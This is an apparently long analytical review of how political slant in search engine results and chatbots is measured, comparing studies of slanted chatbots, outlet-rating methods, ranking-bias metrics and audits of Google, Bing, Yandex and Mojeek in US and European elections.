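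The table compares each group with people of the same party who used the neutral chatbot. A positive number means opinions moved in a more conservative direction, and a negative number means they moved in a more liberal one. A value of 1.42 means the odds of a more conservative shift were about four times as high as among those who used the neutral chatbot.

| Participants and chatbot | Topic conservatives support | Topic liberals support |
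|---|---|---|
| Democrats, liberal chatbot | −0.85 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Republicans, conservative chatbot | 0.19 (not significant) | 1.42 |
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | −0.79 | 0.20 (not significant) |

Users who shared the chatbot's politics shifted their opinions in two of the four cases, both times against a topic that the other side supports. They did not become significantly more supportive of topics their own side supports. Fisher and colleagues think the Republicans already agreed so strongly with the conservative chatbot that they had little room to shift further. On the topics liberals support, the neutral chatbot used as the baseline also moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, so the liberal chatbot may have had no additional effect.

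In the other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They showed a first budget to the chatbot, discussed it and then submitted a final one. For each party, the changes participants made differed significantly from the neutral group's in all four areas when their politics matched the chatbot's, but in only two when they did not.

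That contrast is limited evidence because a count of significant results is a poor guide to the size of an effect. The largest average changes the paper reports were among people who disagreed with the chatbot. For example, Democrats with a conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7%, and Republicans with a liberal one cut public safety by 6.6%. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the shifts as even stronger among users who shared the chatbot's politics. The safer conclusion is that people who agree with a chatbot can still be influenced by its slant.

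It is hard to say whether the slant served these users badly, because there was no correct budget. A Republican might have put more money into public safety because the chatbot reminded her of a concern she had overlooked, or because it left out a case for education that she would have found persuasive. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the chatbots' persuasion techniques, but the slanted ones stressed different considerations. The conservative chatbot, for example, stressed security and support for veterans. This resembles the filtering in partisan coverage, and it could either help or mislead a user with little time.

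About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased. The researchers found no sign that recognising the bias reduced its effect, but the sample was too small to be sure. The conversations were short, averaging five messages, and the researchers measured opinions and budgets immediately afterwards.

### A trial that would measure the loss

Researchers could directly measure the loss to like-minded users by giving them questions with checkable answers and a choice to make. They could recruit supporters and opponents of a rent cap, record how sure each person is, and randomly assign them to three versions of one search engine. The first would rank pages by relevance, as graded by a panel from both political sides. The second would demote pages that oppose the participant's view, and the third would remove them. This would avoid the main weakness of the CNN comparison,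 in which the alternative to a friendly source was a hostile one.

Participants could look up which buildings a rent cap covers, whether a candidate took money from a developer, and what happened to rents in a city that had adopted a similar cap. About half of the true answers should be unwelcome to each person. Suppose the slanted engine raised participants' accuracy from 80% to 90% on welcome answers and lowered it from 80% to 40% on unwelcome ones. A trial with only welcome answers would show that slant helps users, while an even mixture would show accuracy falling from 80% to 65%. The researchers should report results for the two kinds of answer separately, since nobody knows how they are mixed in ordinary searches.

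The trial should also record how confident people are in their answers. Slanted results can leave them overconfident, as in the rent-cap example, and a score for accuracy alone would not measure that. Small bets on the answers would give participants a reason to state their confidence honestly.

To test the objection from Calvert's work, researchers should show some participants only a one-sentence recommendation and give others time to read. They should tell some participants about the slant, and compare people with firmer and weaker views. They should let another group use other websites, as people can at home.

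Participants should rate the results before they learn how well they did. If like-minded users prefer the slanted engine but answer fewer questions correctly, an operator that relies on their satisfaction will not notice the harm. If they prefer it and answer just as many correctly, the argument that slant harms them would be much weaker, at least for questions of that kind.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65%, such a trial would need about 1,400 like-minded people for each version if everyone answered one question, and fewer if everyone answered several. A chatbot trial could use the same design, with hidden instructions like those that Fisher and colleagues wrote. Choosing the questions might be harder than finding the participants, because researchers who favour rent control could easily pick facts that embarrass its opponents. Two researchers who disagree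 about rent control could get round this by each writing half of the questions.

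## How political slant in search results is measured

In the experiments on slanted rankings, the researchers knew how far the results leaned because they had arranged them. To measure the slant of a real search engine, researchers have to decide which searches to run, how to score each page, how much weight to give the top positions and what mix would count as unslanted. The same results can be rated left-leaning or right-leaning depending on these decisions.

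### Scoring a single result

The easiest method is to score the outlet instead of the page. AllSides, an American company, rates news sources as left, lean left, centre, lean right or right, and a researcher can give every article its publisher's rating. Some of the ratings draw on surveys in which people judge articles without knowing who published them. AllSides' *New Data Solidifies New York Times Bias Rating* (2020) describes one with more than 2,000 participants, who on average rated the New York Times' news section as lean left. AllSides' *New York Times (Opinion)* rates the opinion pages separately, as left, partly because the company found that the paper's editorial board never writes favourably about the Republican Party.

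Researchers can also measure an outlet's slant by who shares its links. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scale, on which an outlet gets −1 if only Democrats share it, 1 if only Republicans do, and 0 if both share it equally. Nobody has to judge the content, but an outlet's reputation can determine its score. If Republicans avoid the New York Times because they think of it as left-wing, it will score as left-wing whatever it prints.

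The third method is to rate a page's slant from its text. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (2026), Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues gave two experts the text and headlines of 3,759 American news articles without naming the outlets. The experts rated slant by considering whether an article used one party's vocabulary, took its position or focused on its favourite issues. The researchers then trained a language model on most of these ratings and used it to score about a million articles that 100 outlets published in 2019.

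The three methods classify one New York Times column in three different ways. Bret Stephens, a conservative columnist, wrote about socialism in Venezuela in January 2019. Under AllSides' rating of the paper's opinion pages, the column counts as left-wing. Its audience score, based on who clicked on it on Facebook, was moderate. Braghieri and colleagues considered the column clearly conservative, and their model scored its text as strongly right-wing.

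The same text can also get different audience scores on different sites. Four news sites ran an Associated Press report on US approvals of visa requests for child brides. The model scored the text 0, but the audience score ranged from −0.53 at Business Insider to 0.55 at the New York Post.

An outlet's average score can also hide variety among its articles. On Twitter, the Wall Street Journal's audience score was −0.34, close to the average of −0.39 for all the links Green and colleagues studied. But its ten articles with the most Republican audiences were largely conservative opinion pieces, while the ten with the most Democratic audiences were all news reports with content that was good for Democrats. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) makes a similar point about Germany, where different political camps may share different articles from the same outlet. In Braghieri and colleagues'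 data, 70% of the variation in slant was within outlets and only 30% was between them.

This matters for search because an engine picks individual pages. An operator who opposed rent control could show the Wall Street Journal's editorials against it and leave out the paper's reports on tenants, and counting outlets would not reveal the slant. Scoring the text is therefore the best of the three methods for search, but it depends on people's judgment. The two experts' scores had a correlation of only 0.56 until a third person settled their disagreements about an article's direction. Both experts also described themselves as weakly liberal. Reassuringly, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with those of Ad Fontes Media, which has each article rated by one person from the left, one from the centre and one from the right.

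### What counts as unslanted

Suppose a search for "effects of rent control" returns ten results: six from left-rated outlets, two from centre-rated and two from right-rated. Whether that is slanted depends on the study's baseline, the mix defined as unslanted.

One possible baseline for measuring slant is equal shares for left and right. Another is the mix of all the pages that match the query, which for a search on rent control might be 60% left, 20% centre and 20% right. A researcher could also use each outlet's accuracy and reach to work out how many results it should get, and might find that the left-rated outlets covering rent control were unusually accurate and widely read.

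| Baseline | Left | Centre | Right | Verdict on a page with 6, 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for left and right | 4 | 2 | 4 | Slanted left |
| Mix of all matching pages | 6 | 2 | 2 | Unslanted |
| Mix expected from accuracy and reach | 7 | 2 | 1 | Slanted slightly right |

The second row is plausible. In Braghieri and colleagues' data, 37% of the articles were neutral, and 75% of the rest leaned left. On the page, six of the eight results that take a side are rated left, which is also 75%. The comparison is rough because Braghieri and colleagues scored the articles' text and covered every political topic.

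Chance also affects how many left-rated pages appear. If an engine drew ten pages at random from a pool that was 60% left-rated, it would return between four and eight left-rated pages about 90% of the time. A single page of results is therefore weak evidence of slant under any baseline, and a difference of one result, as in the last row, could easily be due to chance.

Equal shares make most sense for disputes about values that neither side can settle with facts, and they work badly when one side is wrong. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* uses equal shares as its baseline, partly because many of its questions had no scientific answer and partly because paying people to label every matching page would have cost too much. It accepts that a question such as whether the Holocaust happened needs different treatment.

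A baseline that includes accuracy is the most useful for judging whether slant makes search worse, because accuracy is part of what makes a results page useful. A page with five excellent left-wing articles and five poor right-wing ones would pass a test of equal shares, but a conservative reader would be better served if the poor articles were replaced with excellent right-wing ones, or even with more excellent left-wing ones.

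The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics*, published in June 2019, used accuracy and reach as its baseline. The magazine's staff searched for 31 terms for each day of 2018, using a browser with no history, located in a politically centrist part of Kansas, and collected 175,000 links from Google's news tab. For each term, they predicted every site's share of the links from its popularity on social media, how often it covered the topic, and its quality. They measured quality using fact-checkers' ratings, Pulitzer prizes and a YouGov poll on how far Americans trusted 37 sources.

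If Google favoured the left, left-wing sites should have received more links than the model predicted and right-wing sites fewer. The Economist found no such pattern. Centre-left sites such as the New York Times received the most links, but only about as many as predicted, while Fox News received more than predicted. Most far-right sites and Daily Kos, a far-left site, received few links because they had poor trust scores.

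The overall result hid slants in both directions. The New York Times was over-represented in searches for "Trump", and Fox News in searches for "crime". The Economist attributes this to Google boosting articles that attract many clicks. It says the most inflammatory stories about Trump come from the left, while gory crime stories are more common on the right.

The magazine admitted that if fact-checkers and Pulitzer judges are partisan, its model will be biased too. This is a serious weakness because Google's own raters probably use similar standards. If both groups unfairly marked down right-wing outlets, the model would predict few right-wing links, Google would show few, and the comparison would find no slant. The trust poll offers some protection because it surveyed the public instead of journalists, but it measured trust, not accuracy. The study is good evidence that Google's news results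 did not favour the left beyond what these measures of quality and popularity would predict, but it cannot show that the measures were fair.

### Separating the pool from the ranking

A researcher who can see every item that matches a query can work out how much of the slant the ranking added. *Quantifying Search Bias* did this for Twitter with three definitions:

input bias = the average score of all posts that match the query

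output bias = the average score of the posts shown, with more weight on higher positions

ranking bias = output bias − input bias

Input bias is the slant a user would see, on average, if the engine showed matching posts at random. During a week in December 2015 that included a Republican and a Democratic presidential debate, the researchers recorded the top 20 results for 25 queries every ten minutes and compared them with 8.2 million matching posts. They scored each post from −1 (most Republican) to 1 (most Democratic) based on its author's politics, which they inferred from the accounts the author followed.

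| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Chris Christie | 0.27 | −0.41 | −0.14 |

The results for Bernie Sanders leaned heavily towards the Democrats, but more than three quarters of that lean was already in the pool of posts being ranked, because most people who posted about him were Democrats. The ranking added slightly more Democratic lean to Hillary Clinton's results, but they still ended up far less Democratic than Sanders's. For Chris Christie, a Republican, the ranking turned a Democratic-leaning pool into Republican-leaning results. Sanders would have seemed the clearest case of a biased algorithm to someone who looked only at the output, but the algorithm changed Christie's results much more.

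Even a large ranking bias is not evidence that a search engine ranks posts by their politics. When researchers ranked posts about Christie by retweets alone, the ranking bias was −0.40, almost the same as the −0.41 in Twitter's own ranking. The retweet ranking had this slant because the most popular posts came from Republicans, although most of the people who posted about him leaned Democratic.

The scores are also based on the politics of each post's author, not on the opinions in the post. A positive score for Donald Trump means that Democrats wrote many of the posts, and the examples in the paper criticise or mock him. To test how well authors' politics matched their words, the researchers had people rate 881 posts without seeing who wrote them. Posts rated strongly partisan came from an author on the same side about three quarters of the time or more, but for mildly partisan posts, the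 author's politics gave little or no indication of the post's slant.

This method is much harder to use on web search because Google does not publish a list of every page that matches a query. It can also miss slant that an operator introduces by removing pages from the index. Suppose an index holds 60 left-wing and 40 right-wing pages about rent control, and the operator deletes 20 of the right-wing ones. The pool is now 75% left-wing instead of 60%. If the ranking keeps that proportion, a researcher who measures the pool from the index will find a ranking bias of zero, although the operator has made the results more slanted.

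### Position, wording and real users

Researchers usually give higher positions more weight, but they disagree about how much more. Suppose the two right-rated results on the rent-control page come first, the two centre-rated ones next and the six left-rated ones last. The table shows each side's share of the total weight under four methods. *Evaluation Metrics* uses the first three, and *Quantifying Search Bias* uses the last.

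| Method | Weight of first result compared with tenth | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | Equal | 60% | 20% |
| Discounted gain, as in nDCG | 3.5 times | 44% | 36% |
| Rank-biased precision | 7.5 times | 34% | 40% |
| Average of running averages | 29 times | 26% | 49% |

The same ten links in the same order lean left by the first two methods and right by the other two. Each method is valid for a different kind of reader. The plain count suits someone who reads all ten results. Rank-biased precision, as used here, assumes that a reader who has looked at one result has an 80% chance of going on to the next. The last row is probably the closest fit for someone who reads one or two pages and stops.

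*Evaluation Metrics* also separates a page's stance from its ideology. Stance is whether the page supports or opposes a proposition, and ideology is which political side would welcome that stance. An article in favour of legal abortion and one in favour of the American embargo on Cuba both have a supportive stance, but the first is liberal and the second is conservative. An engine that returned only articles for legal abortion and against the embargo would show no overall preference for either stance, but all its results would be liberal.

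The researchers sent 57 questions, such as "Should Abortion Be Legal?", to the news searches of Google and Bing. Three paid workers read each of the top ten articles and labelled it as for, against, neutral or irrelevant. Other workers decided whether liberals or conservatives would favour a "yes" to each question. For each query, the researchers subtracted the weight of one side's articles from the weight of the other's. They then took two averages. In the first, opposite slants cancel out, so an engine that leaned left on "Trump" and right on "crime" would appear balanced. The second measures the size of the slant but not its direction.

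Neither engine significantly favoured one stance, but both significantly favoured liberal answers. With every position counted equally, the top ten results included on average about 1.4 more liberal than conservative articles on one engine and 1.3 more on the other. When the researchers ignored the direction of the slant, one engine was significantly more slanted than the other, but only if higher-ranked results counted for more.

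The more slanted engine also returned more relevant articles, but part of this link could come from how the slant score is calculated. Irrelevant articles count as zero, so an engine that returns more of them has fewer articles that can show a slant. The stance ratings are also open to doubt, because agreement between the workers was only fair, at 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The conversion from stance to ideology is open to doubt too, because it treats any article in favour of medical marijuana as liberal, even if a conservative wrote it for conservative reasons.

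The wording of a query can affect the measured slant as much as the method does. In *Quantifying Search Bias*, results for "republican debate" had an output bias of 0.53, compared with 0.31 for "rep debate" and 0.04 for the hashtag "#gopdebate", although all three referred to the same event. The researchers left out hashtags that took a side, such as "#hillarycantdebate". The debate questions in *Evaluation Metrics* are also neutral, but its researchers acknowledge that people may not search that way.

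Most of these studies used automated searches from a browser with no history or account. This method suits the study of operator alignment, because an operator who favours its own views will do so for a stranger too, but it does not show what people actually see. Some researchers have therefore asked volunteers to install a browser extension that records their results. Those results reflect personalisation and each person's wording, so a slant in them may come from the user. A researcher could separate personalisation from wording by running the volunteers' queries through a clean browser at the same time. If conservatives' results still leaned right in the clean browser, their wording would be a better explanation than their history.

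### Audits designed to reach a verdict

An audit is much less informative if whoever runs it chooses the method to get a particular answer. In August 2025 the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative American group that campaigns against liberal bias in the media, tested Google's new Preferred Sources setting. Its researchers chose four right-leaning outlets as preferred sources and searched for "DC crime", "DNI Tulsi Gabbard" and "Trump Russia Ukraine". They used the Brave browser with a private connection, ignored any site that AllSides had not rated, and merged AllSides' five ratings into three.

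The Media Research Center (MRC) counted 18 results from the left, 11 from the right and 10 from the centre, and concluded that left-wing sources dominated. (It gave the total as 36, but these figures add up to 39.) The count left out a section of the page called "From your sources", which users had to click to expand. By the MRC's own figures, including it would have given 23 results from the right and 18 from the left. The MRC argued that Google had hidden the section, which is a fair complaint about the design of the page, but its conclusion still depended on leaving that section out.

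Three queries are far too few, and all of them concerned news about the Trump administration. The MRC did not state a baseline, but one of its vice presidents said articles on both sides should be the default, which suggests equal shares.

AllSides' *Google Search* reports a larger count, from August 2024, of 545 articles that Google showed over two weeks for ten searches, such as "Economy News" and "Gun Control News". Outlets on the left supplied 68% of the articles, but the figures for the individual ratings add up to 104%, so at least one must be wrong. Nine of the ten most frequent outlets were rated lean left, including the New York Times, CNN and the Associated Press. These are large news organisations, so they would also appear often under a model based on reach. AllSides headlined the analysis "Google Search Biased 68% to the Left", but its official rating of Google Search is still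 "Not Rated".

The MRC's later work on Google News, a separate service, is harder to dismiss. In December 2025 it recorded the top 20 stories each day. Of the 522 stories from outlets with an AllSides rating, 367 came from the left, 148 from the centre and seven from the right. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and it would count as a slant if the baseline were equal shares. It probably would also count as one if the baseline were the mix of published articles, since about 16% of the articles in Braghieri and colleagues' data leaned right. The count alone does not show how much of the gap comes from differences in the outlets' accuracy and reach.

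*The MRC vs. Google*, a post on the blog conwebwatch that quotes these figures, objects that AllSides is itself biased to the right and wrongly places mainstream outlets such as the Associated Press on the left. The blog is openly hostile to the MRC and offers no count of its own. AllSides' survey partly answers the objection, at least for the New York Times, because liberals, centrists and conservatives all rated its articles without knowing the source. But a fair rating of an outlet can still be wrong for a particular article, as it would be for the neutral report on child brides. When 14 stories from right-rated outlets appeared in January 2026, the MRC itself complained that few of them favoured the right and that two came from The Bulwark, which is critical of Trump. It judged these stories by their content, but had not done so for the hundreds it counted as left-wing.

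Some users openly judge search engines by how well the results support their cause. Williams and Carley (2025) call these evaluations "cause-advancing audits" in *How alt-tech users evaluate search engines*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They studied a politics board on 4chan, an anonymous forum where many users hold far-right views. They found 1,218 comments between January 2018 and July 2024 that compared at least three search engines and recommended one or more.

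Some commenters searched for pictures of groups such as American inventors and preferred the engine that showed the fewest non-white people. Others counted the results that matched their views, or treated fact-checking sites near the top as a sign of a bad engine. Many simply disparaged an engine, often with antisemitic claims about its owners. Others searched for a particular page and checked whether each engine returned it. This last test is reasonable, whatever the page, because it measures whether an engine has left something out.

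Commenters ranked Yandex, a Russian search engine, best more often than any other engine. They ranked it best 322 times and worst 213 times, while they ranked Google best 139 times and worst 298 times. A language model extracted these rankings, and its choice of the top engine overlapped only moderately with that of two human readers, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The comments also come from one unusual forum and are weak evidence about most people who search for politics.

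They do show that some users look for an engine that agrees with them and call it better. One commenter tested ten engines with the query "vaccine injuries", complained that Google returned fact-checkers, and praised Yandex. Whether Yandex served him better depends on why he was searching, as with the user who marked down the tenant study.

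## What audits of search engines have found

Some academic audits of search engines have found a lean to the left, some a lean to the right, and some no lean at all. The researchers studied different engines, countries and topics, and they counted different things.

### Early audits of Google

Early audits mostly looked for filter bubbles, which form when an engine personalises results to match what a user already believes. For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) recruited 187 people after President Trump's inauguration in 2017 and recorded their Google results through a browser extension. They scored each website's political lean by which registered voters shared its links on Twitter. They found little evidence of filter bubbles, and the lean of the results varied with the query and the part of the page. Results near the bottom leaned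 further left than those near the top, so giving more weight to the top positions moved the average to the right.

Stanford researchers audited the first page of Google results for every candidate for federal office in the 2018 elections. They reported in 2019 that they had found no evidence of bias for or against either party.

A 2023 study in *Nature* used a browser extension to save the Google results participants saw and compared these with their browsing histories, as Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude* explains. Democrats and Republicans saw results that differed little in ideology, according to Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*, but they chose to read more partisan sources than Google had shown them. If Google shows both groups similar results, personalisation cannot explain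 most of any political lean in them. The lean could still come from the pages Google has to draw on, how it ranks them or how users word their queries.

In the largest audit, *Searching for Elected Officials* (2025), Wan, Guo and colleagues searched Google every day from September to December 2020 for members of the US House of Representatives, using locations in all 435 districts and Washington, DC. They collected 20.1 million results pages. The partisanship of the results did not differ significantly between Democratic and Republican members, and searches for the same member from different places gave similar results. Google favoured websites and social media accounts that the politicians controlled over news media, and reliable news over unreliable news.

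This is good evidence that Google treated the two parties' members alike when people searched for them by name. It is weaker evidence about other political searches, because a person who types a politician's name usually wants that politician's own pages, which a search engine can return without any political judgment.

### Google and Bing before the 2024 US election

During the 2024 campaign, Trump claimed that Google's results and search suggestions favoured Kamala Harris (Bruns, 2026, *Patterns in Search Results for Queries about the 2024 US Election*). Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues audited Google and Bing during that campaign (2025, *Search engines in polarized media environment*). They programmed browsers to send queries from several states, once a month from June to October and then daily from 23 October to 10 November. The browsers deleted their cookies after each query to limit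 personalisation. The researchers collected 305,901 results and looked up the news outlets among them in Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that rates outlets from extreme left to extreme right.

About half of the news results came from left-leaning outlets, compared with 15% to 35% from right-leaning ones. Of the ten most frequent outlets, only Fox News leaned right. Left-leaning outlets were more common on both engines, whether the query named a Democrat, a Republican or no one. Searches from Los Angeles were no more likely to return left-leaning outlets than searches from Dallas.

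All 305,901 results came from a dozen queries, such as "donald trump" and "elections united states", that the browsers repeated many times, so the sample is smaller than that number suggests. The study also had no baseline like The Economist's for how many results each outlet should have received. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that the engines may have treated some right-leaning outlets as less reliable after controversies over their coverage of the 2020 election. If so, ranking by quality could explain part of the gap. The researchers did not analyse the articles, so they could not say whether the results were more favourable to Harris than to Trump.

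Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* that Google's results leaned the opposite way in the same election. In the week before the vote, they ran 12 queries on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from 15 American counties and collected 2,903 results pages. They looked for parties, politicians and issues in the headlines and web addresses instead of rating outlets, and used two voter surveys to identify which issues mattered more to each party's supporters.

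On Google, 83% of the issues mentioned mattered more to Republicans. Excluding the economy, which was important to many voters in both parties, the figure was 62%. The other three engines were more balanced. All four mentioned the two parties about equally often, with a small but consistent tilt towards Republicans.

Search results can lean towards Republican voters' concerns without favouring Republican policies. A headline about Harris's plan to lower grocery prices would probably count on the Republican side in this audit, because it concerns the economy. Damião and colleagues argue that the choice of issues still matters, since research shows that an issue's prominence can influence how people vote. Their finding is therefore evidence about which issues Google drew attention to, not about whether a Republican would have liked the articles.

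### The 2024 European election

Damião and colleagues also audited the four engines before the European Parliament election of June 2024. They ran six neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal, and collected 11,640 results. Most of these led to general information about the election. On Bing, only 7% mentioned a party, politician or political group.

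When the results mentioned a party, it was most often from the radical right. On Google, the radical right's share of mentions was 32 percentage points above its previous electoral strength, 30 points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. The other engines showed a similar pattern, which appeared even in Ireland and Portugal, where these parties were weak. Google in Germany and Austria was the exception.

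These gaps are large, but the audit's "radical right" category was broad and also included parties that experts classify as regionalist or religious. The researchers did not record whether mentions were favourable, and they accept that many may have been negative. They list several possible causes that their data can't separate, including higher demand for information about these parties, better search engine optimisation and deliberate changes by the companies.

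Schultheiß and colleagues studied the same election in Germany and found a slight lean to the left. They took their 38 queries from Wahl-O-Mat, a German federal agency's website where users respond to political statements and see how their answers compare with those of the parties. The researchers collected 752 pages from Google and Bing in late May 2024. Five students read each page and judged whether it agreed with the statement, disagreed or was neutral. The researchers then entered each search engine's most common stance on each statement into Wahl-O-Mat to compare it with the parties' positions.

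| Party | Match with Google | Match with Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 57% | 54% |
| Greens | 54% | 57% |
| Free Democrats (economically liberal) | 50% | 50% |
| Christian Democrats (centre-right) | 47% | 45% |
| Alternative for Germany (far-right) | 47% | 45% |

The gap between left and right was only about ten points. Both engines' results best matched a tiny party that campaigns only for medical research into ageing and had answered "neutral" to every statement; the match was 92% for Google. About half of all the pages were neutral, so the results overall were much closer to neutrality than to any left-wing programme.

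Some of Bing's lean may come from its sources. Of the 81 pages from public authorities on Bing that agreed with a statement, 55 came from the European Union's own website. EU institutions seldom publish arguments against the EU, so an engine that relies on their pages will tend to match poorly with parties that oppose it. The students agreed with one another only slightly (0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between parties are uncertain.

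### Engines that rank differently from Google

In both elections, researchers tested only Google and engines with fairly similar results. Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization*, included two engines that behave differently, the Russian engine Yandex and a small British one, Mojeek. From April to June 2024 they ran about 1,300 queries on gay and transgender issues in Britain, Germany and France. Some queries were neutral, such as "gay rights", and others hostile, such as "gay agenda". The researchers analysed 561,317 results using ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores websites for credibility and records their political orientation.

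At least three quarters of the results on Google and Bing came from sites with no political leaning, and the rest leaned slightly left. Yandex and Mojeek returned more sites with a political leaning, and for queries about topics rather than people, nearly twice as many of those sites leaned right as left. The choice of engine affected the results more than the user's country or the wording of the query.

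The engines also differed in how often they showed low-credibility sites, which supplied an average of 0.1 first-page results on Bing, 0.3 on Google, 1.9 on Yandex and 2.9 on Mojeek. A conservative who switched from Google to Mojeek would see more outlets on his own side, but many would be unreliable. For queries about topics, 72% of Mojeek's right-leaning results came from sources with low NewsGuard credibility scores, compared with about 16% of Google's and Bing's.

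This resembles the harm to like-minded users predicted in the argument against political ranking, because they get results that they agree with more but that are less reliable. However, the audit does not show that political ranking caused it. Mojeek deliberately gives more prominence to less well-known sites, which could lower the average quality without any preference for right-wing sites. The comparison also depends on NewsGuard judging left-wing and right-wing sites by the same standard.

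### How users' wording changes the results

Part of the slant in search results comes from users. In *Searching for Affirmation*, Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2025) studied students at an American university who had different views on abortion. An earlier version, *Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* (2024), describes the method. In June 2022, 227 students answered questions about their views. They then imagined seeing social media posts, such as one about a doctor who had lost his licence for performing an illegal abortion, and wrote down what they would type into Google to learn more. They ran some of these searches and copied the results.

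Students who opposed abortion and students who supported abortion rights got different search results. Their queries were similar in meaning and style but used different words. Opponents of abortion were more likely to see right-leaning news sources, and the titles and snippets each group saw tended to use words that group associates with its own position.

To separate wording from personalisation, the researchers ran the students' queries again on a laboratory computer with none of their search history. The effect of wording shrank but remained, so the students' choice of words explained part of the difference in results. Nearly all the students were aged 18 to 20, and they were searching about one unusually divisive subject, so the effect could be weaker among other people or on other subjects. Makhortykh and colleagues cite earlier research on the 2018 American midterms in which Democratic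 and Republican voters chose different search terms but got largely the same sources.

In their own audit, the monthly Bing searches for Democratic names returned left-leaning outlets 61.2% of the time, compared with 52.5% for Republican names. Republican names raised the odds of a right-leaning outlet by about 50% to 65% in the ordinary results of both engines, and roughly tripled them in the box of news stories that Google showed above those results.

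*Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, by Amrit Poudel and Tim Weninger, found instead that adding "Trump" to a news search moved the average outlet in the results to the left on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. In late September 2024, Poudel and Weninger searched all three for each of 57 debate topics alone, with "Biden" added and with "Trump" added. They rated the outlets using the same database as Makhortykh and colleagues. They suggest that the engines may be balancing the slant they detect in a query, or that left-leaning outlets write more about Trump because they oppose him.

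The wording of a search can affect more than the political leaning of its results. Poudel and Weninger used a language model to classify headlines and found that adding a politician's name to a search brought up more stories about conflict and campaign tactics. Topics without a name also returned slightly more factual sources than topics with "Biden" added. Users of any political leaning who want to know what a policy does may therefore get less useful results if they name a politician. The headline classifications are somewhat uncertain, since human readers often disagreed about them.

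None of these researchers tested how a user's wording combines with an operator's slant, but together they could hide opposing views from someone who agrees with the operator. Suppose a neutral query about rent control returns ten pages, five of them in favour. An opponent of rent control instead types "rent control failures" and gets only two favourable pages. If the operator also opposes rent control and demotes those two, she sees none. A supporter who types "rent control successes" might start with eight favourable pages and still see six after the operator demotes two. The operator demotes two pages for each user, but only the opponent loses every page that disagrees with her. The loss would be smaller if she chose those words because she wanted only the failures.

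### How two sound audits can reach opposite signs

| Audit | Engines and places | What the researchers scored | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Google, United States | Results for House members' names | No difference by party |
| Makhortykh and colleagues | Google and Bing, United States | News outlets | Left |
| Damião and colleagues | Google, United States | Issues in headlines | Towards Republicans' concerns |
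| Damião and colleagues | Four engines, five EU countries | Parties and politicians in headlines | Radical right |
| Schultheiß and colleagues | Google and Bing, Germany | Stance of each page | Slightly left |
| Rönnback and colleagues | Google and Bing, three countries | Websites | Slightly left |
| Rönnback and colleagues | Yandex and Mojeek, three countries | Websites, for queries about topics | Right |

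Audits that rated outlets or websites have generally found that Google and Bing return more results from the left than from the right. The main disagreement is with Damião and colleagues, who counted something else.

If a centre-left newspaper printed an article headlined "Far-right party's plan to leave the EU would cost jobs", a researcher who rates outlets would count it as left-leaning, while one who counts mentions would record an appearance by the radical right. A juror asked whether the page supports leaving the EU would probably say no, which matches the position of the centre-left and centre-right parties. All three would have applied their method correctly. If such articles are common, a search engine's results can come mostly from left-leaning outlets and still mention the radical right more than any other group.

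The two audits of the European election also conflict less than they appear to in the table. Google in Germany was one of the exceptions to the pattern that Damião and colleagues found, so their results conflict with those of Schultheiß and colleagues most clearly for Bing.

Adding "Trump" moved results to the left in one audit, while Republican names moved them to the right in another. This difference is harder to explain. The queries may be responsible, since "donald trump" alone returns general coverage of him, but "gun control Trump" may bring up articles that criticise his policy. The two teams also calculated slant differently. Makhortykh and colleagues counted the outlets on each side, whereas Poudel and Weninger averaged scores from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right).

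An example shows how both calculations could be right about the same results:

| Outlets in the results | Without "Trump" | With "Trump" |
|---|---|---|
| Left (−2) | 0 | 4 |
| Left-centre (−1) | 5 | 0 |
| Unbiased (0) | 3 | 3 |
| Right-centre (1) | 2 | 3 |
| Share on the left | 50% | 40% |
| Share on the right | 20% | 30% |
| Average score | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Adding "Trump" to a query brings up fewer left-wing outlets and more right-wing ones, but the outlets' average political leaning moves left. This may be because the remaining left-wing outlets are more partisan. Poudel and Weninger found that "Trump" queries drew more partisan outlets, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

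The date of an audit can also reverse its result. On 3 November 2024, the share of left-leaning outlets in Google's news box was 13.5 percentage points higher in searches for Democratic names than in searches for Republican ones. The next day it was 17.8 points lower. Google's ordinary results changed much less. Poudel and Weninger collected all their news-search data within ten hours, so repeating those searches on another day might have given a different result.

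### Whether users found what they needed

Most of these researchers measured which sources, parties or opinions appeared, and did not check whether users could have found answers to their questions. Poudel and Weninger came closer by measuring how reliable the sources were, as did Rönnback and colleagues. But a reliable source may not have the answer a user needs. For example, the only list of buildings covered by a new rent cap may come from a tenants' union with no credibility score.

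Lurie and Mulligan (2021) checked how well Google searches worked for people in California trying to find out who represents them in Congress, and found that about 10% of the top results were likely to mislead them. Of the misleading results, 70% were in featured snippets, the short answers that Google shows above the ordinary links. The causes included Google's heavy reliance on Wikipedia and a lack of accurate data that software could use to match places to their representatives.

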